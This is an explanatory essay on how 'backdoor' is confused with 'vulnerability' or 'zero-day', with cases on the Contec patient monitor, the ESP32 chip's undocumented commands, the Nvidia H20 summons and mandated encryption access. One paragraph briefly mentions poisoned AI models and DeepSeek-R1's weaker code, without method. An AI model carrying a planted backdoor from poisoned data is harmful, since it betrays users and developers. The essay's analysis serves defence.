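CISA judged it very unlikely that the function was a clumsy way to install updates. A normal update feature would check the files, record the version and leave a log. CISA also pointed out that an IP address is easier to disown than a registered domain name.

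The security company Claroty published a different explanation on 2 February, after its researchers had bought a monitor and studied the software on its memory chip. Hospitals can connect these monitors to a central computer, and Contec's manuals told them to give that computer the address CISA had found, 202.114.4.119. Companies that resold the monitor under other names gave the same instruction. In a hospital that followed it, the monitor would contact the hospital's own computer. But the address was not reserved for private networks, so in a hospital with different settings, the request could go out over the internet to the university.

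Claroty concluded that the monitor most likely had "an insecure/vulnerable design" rather than a hidden backdoor. Its researchers could start the update only by pressing a button while the device booted, and they found no file server at the university's address. They had already demonstrated an attack through this design at a conference in 2022, using a computer they had set to that address. By the looser definition, the flaw was therefore a zero-day for more than two years before CISA's warning.

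CISA partly revised its account on 25 February, in *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*. CISA now said that the function ran when someone tried to update the device from the user menu, which supports the explanation it had thought very unlikely. It still called this function a "backdoor". It also added a nearly identical function that Claroty had reported, which ran when someone pressed the button during start-up, but labelled that one only "hidden functionality".

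Claroty's evidence about intent is strong, because a spy would be unlikely to print the address in the manual. But Contec still designed the product badly. The device sent patient data without anyone pressing a button, and a hospital could easily have read the manual without realising that the wrong network settings would send the data outside. Contec also left the update function in the repaired software it sent CISA in December 2024.

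The monitor's most severe flaw was a separate, ordinary memory error that let an attacker run code by sending the device a specially made message. CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 and the supposed backdoor's 7.5, so anyone who read only about the backdoor would have missed the more serious problem.

At first, hospitals needed to take the same steps whichever explanation was right. The FDA told them to unplug the monitor's network cable and turn off its wireless connection, or to stop using the device if they couldn't. Network staff could also block the university's addresses. In July 2025, Contec released a patch that removed the monitor's networking completely, and the FDA advised that only trained staff install it.

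A hospital's next steps depended on why the function was there. If someone had planted it, the hospital would have had to search the rest of its network for intruders. If it was a bad design, a hospital that relied on central monitoring could make sure traffic to the address reached only its own computer. Claroty suggested this as a stopgap, but recommended replacing the monitors unless Contec fixed them.

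SC World, a security news site, added Claroty's conclusion to the top of its story, but others kept repeating the original claim. In June 2025, Florida's attorney general issued subpoenas to Contec and a Miami company that resold the monitors. His office accused Contec of concealing serious problems, including a built-in "backdoor" (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). Some of the allegations, such as a false claim of FDA approval, did not depend on the backdoor claim. In July, five months after Claroty's report, the American Hospital Association (2025) told its members about the patch and wrote that the software "also had a backdoor".

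### The ESP32 chip

The ESP32, a chip that costs about €2, connects smart locks, lights and other cheap devices to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Its Chinese maker, Espressif, had sold a billion by 2023. In March 2025, researchers from the Spanish security company Tarlogic gave a talk in Madrid about tools for testing Bluetooth devices. INCIBE's *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that they had found 29 undocumented commands in the chip. Some could read or change its memory, and others could send types of Bluetooth messages that programs normally can't.

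All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway* reports that Tarlogic's press release described the commands as a backdoor, although the talk did not. Slashdot's *Undocumented 'Backdoor' Found In Chinese Bluetooth Chip Used By a Billion Devices* preserves the release's original wording, that Tarlogic "has detected a backdoor in the ESP32". The release warned that attackers could use it to "permanently infect" phones, computers and medical equipment. One Slashdot reader wrongly concluded that any Bluetooth speaker within range could send the commands, which would be reasonable to expect of a backdoor in a radio chip.

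Jain (2025) explains Espressif's side in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*. Bluetooth software has a host layer, which handles tasks such as pairing and encryption, and a controller layer, which runs the radio. The host sends commands to the controller, and chipmakers add their own commands for setting up and debugging the hardware. In most ESP32 products, both layers belong to one program on one chip, so an attacker must already be running code on the chip to send the undocumented commands. That code can change the memory without them. A reader of Hackaday (2025) compared the commands to a door to a secret room, which a burglar can use only from inside the house. Nobody can send the commands by radio or over the internet unless the product has some other flaw.

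Some products use the ESP32 only as a radio for another computer, which sends it commands through a cable. Someone who had broken into that computer or could reach the cable might use the commands to take control of the chip. This is a real but limited weakness. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the official catalogue entry, rates its severity at 6.8 and specifies that an attacker needs physical access.

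Three days after the talk, Tarlogic added a note to its press release saying that "hidden feature" was a better term than "backdoor", but the release still includes a line announcing that the chip "has a backdoor". The next day, Espressif (2025) complained that some news reports had not changed either. The researcher Xeno Kovah, whose rebuttal Hackaday summarises, argued that chips from Texas Instruments, Broadcom and others had similar commands. By Tarlogic's original standard, millions of those chips would also have backdoors.

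Tarlogic still had a point about supply chains when it argued that someone who tampered with a device before sale could use the commands to hide malicious code in the chip. Jain replied that such a person would already have full control, but that doesn't address how well they could hide the code. Even so, the commands would be a tool for planting a backdoor rather than a backdoor themselves.

People who owned a smart lock or light with this chip only needed to install their usual updates. Manufacturers needed to check whether their products sent commands to the chip through a cable and, if so, protect the computer at the other end. They could also disable the debugging commands by installing the fix described in Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025). Espressif documented its other commands at the same time.

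### Nvidia's H20

The same confusion has affected disputes about AI hardware. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for sale in China under American export rules. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks.

Reports differed on which risks the regulator meant. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's phrase as "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors". Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, writes "backdoor safety risks", and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) uses "a backdoor vulnerability". heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* mentions backdoors in its headline, but only a "vulnerability" in the passage it translates. The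 Chinese statement puts the words for "vulnerability" and "backdoor" next to each other without an "and", which may explain the differences. The wording matters because a company can answer a question about vulnerabilities with a list of bugs and patches, while a question about backdoors also concerns its honesty.

The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Even if this was true, it would show only that Nvidia could build such functions, not that the H20 had them. In Geopolitechs' translation of the statement, the regulator mentions no test of an H20. Caixin's report went further than that translation, describing the technologies as "built into the chip".

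China did have some reason to worry. In May 2025, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, also proposed looking into ways to verify where chips were. But a location check required by law and disclosed by the seller is not hidden, and it does not necessarily let anyone switch the chip off.

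In a statement quoted by Tang, Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The company opposed American proposals for built-in controls in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post also blurs the terms, because it calls secret backdoors "dangerous vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated" and mentions them alongside Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in processors.

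Nvidia's denial could not settle the question, because outsiders cannot easily prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function, especially if activating that function requires a secret key. The regulator could have made a much stronger case by showing an H20 responding to an outside command. It could also have asked Nvidia narrower questions, such as whether the chip could report its location, who could disable it, and whether the owner could turn those functions off.

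The suspicion, though unproven, may have affected sales. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Security may not have been the only reason, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Similar mistakes can happen with AI models, as the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's weaker code shows. A bug's age alone is not evidence that someone planted it, since honest mistakes can survive for decades. Old bugs that AI finds, like the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, could still look suspicious. The opposite mistake would be to call a poisoned model a zero-day and wait for a patch, when its developer also has to find out who tampered with the data.

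### Is openly required access a backdoor?

In the debate about encryption, many people use "backdoor" for access that a government demands openly. In February 2016, the FBI sought a court order to make Apple write software that would let investigators guess the passcode to a terrorist's iPhone without limit. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote that the government had asked the company "to build a backdoor to the iPhone". Officials had tried to avoid the word. In 2014, James Comey, then the FBI's director, said of such access, "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency".

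Under a strict definition, the software the FBI requested would not have been a backdoor, because the request was public and the phone's legal owner, a county government, had agreed to the search. The case ended when the FBI paid an outside party for another way into the phone. That method used a flaw already in the phone, which was probably a zero-day in the strict sense, since the FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked.

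There is a good case for using the word "backdoor" broadly. An official way past encryption creates much the same technical danger as a secret one, because outsiders may steal the key or take over the mechanism, as an intruder did at Juniper. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps, and public knowledge of the law did not make those systems safer. In 2024, US officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

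A public law can lead to secret access. In early 2025, the British government reportedly used a secret order to demand access to encrypted backups that even Apple could not read. Apple then stopped offering that level of encryption to new users in Britain. Anyone could read the law behind the order, but customers could not have learned from it that their own backups were affected. Critics also have a practical reason to say "backdoor", because most people understand it more quickly than "exceptional access", which makes such access sound rarer than it may turn out to be.

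The case against using "backdoor" broadly is that secrecy matters. Voters can oppose a published law, experts can examine the design, and customers can choose another product, but none of them can respond to a backdoor they have never heard of. The broad use also obscures the difference between a company that obeys a public law and one that secretly betrays its customers.

Using "backdoor" broadly can also weaken the critics' argument. If they object to a proposal mainly because it is a "backdoor", officials can reply, as Comey did, that they want to act openly, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the danger of a stolen key. Zdziarski doesn't need the word to object, since he considers an openly imposed surveillance tool worse than a backdoor. Critics would lose little by calling the access "mandated" and explaining that it carries the same technical risks as a backdoor. They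 could keep "backdoor" for cases like the British order, where the government tries to stop users from finding out.

### What the confusion costs

People who confuse the terms may choose the wrong remedy. Ten days before the Nvidia summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have deliberately put backdoors in their products. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry's recommended defences included regular updates to operating systems. Updates are a good defence against known mistakes, but a manufacturer that had planted a backdoor could use its own updates to keep it there. The ministry's other suggestions, such as using Chinese-made products for secret work and watching for unusual network traffic, suited the threat better.

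The opposite mistake is to replace a supplier because of flaws that its competitors also have. New America quotes the researcher Nicholas Weaver, who said the "dirty secret" of the world's computing infrastructure is that every telecommunications provider's systems have vulnerabilities. A country that replaced Huawei only because its equipment had vulnerabilities would need to check that the new equipment had fewer.

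Confusion can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Calling the ESP32 commands a backdoor made Espressif look like a saboteur, though Kovah found the same practice at several other chipmakers. The Contec warning cast suspicion on a university that may only have owned an internet address. Nationality makes such accusations easier to believe, and Slashdot's headline called the ESP32 a "Chinese Bluetooth chip". Vague language can also help guilty companies, because customers may never ask who put a hidden password in a product if the manufacturer can describe it as a "vulnerability".

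False alarms also make people less likely to believe real warnings, and loose use of the word "backdoor" quickly makes it uninformative. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers report 1,000 suspicious flaws, 50 of which were planted deliberately, and journalists call 45 of those 50 backdoors. If journalists also use the word for half of the other 950 flaws, there will be 520 "backdoor" stories, and only about 9% will be true. If they use it for 5% of the others, about half of the stories will be true.

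A correction can also mislead people if they take "not a backdoor" to mean "not a problem". Several Hackaday readers dismissed the ESP32 story as a "nothingburger", which was nearly right for most products but not for those that send commands to the chip through a cable. The same reaction to the Contec correction would have been dangerous. Claroty rejected the word "backdoor" but still urged hospitals to fix the problem as a priority, because the monitors could send patients' data to a stranger's computer whether or not anyone had intended it.
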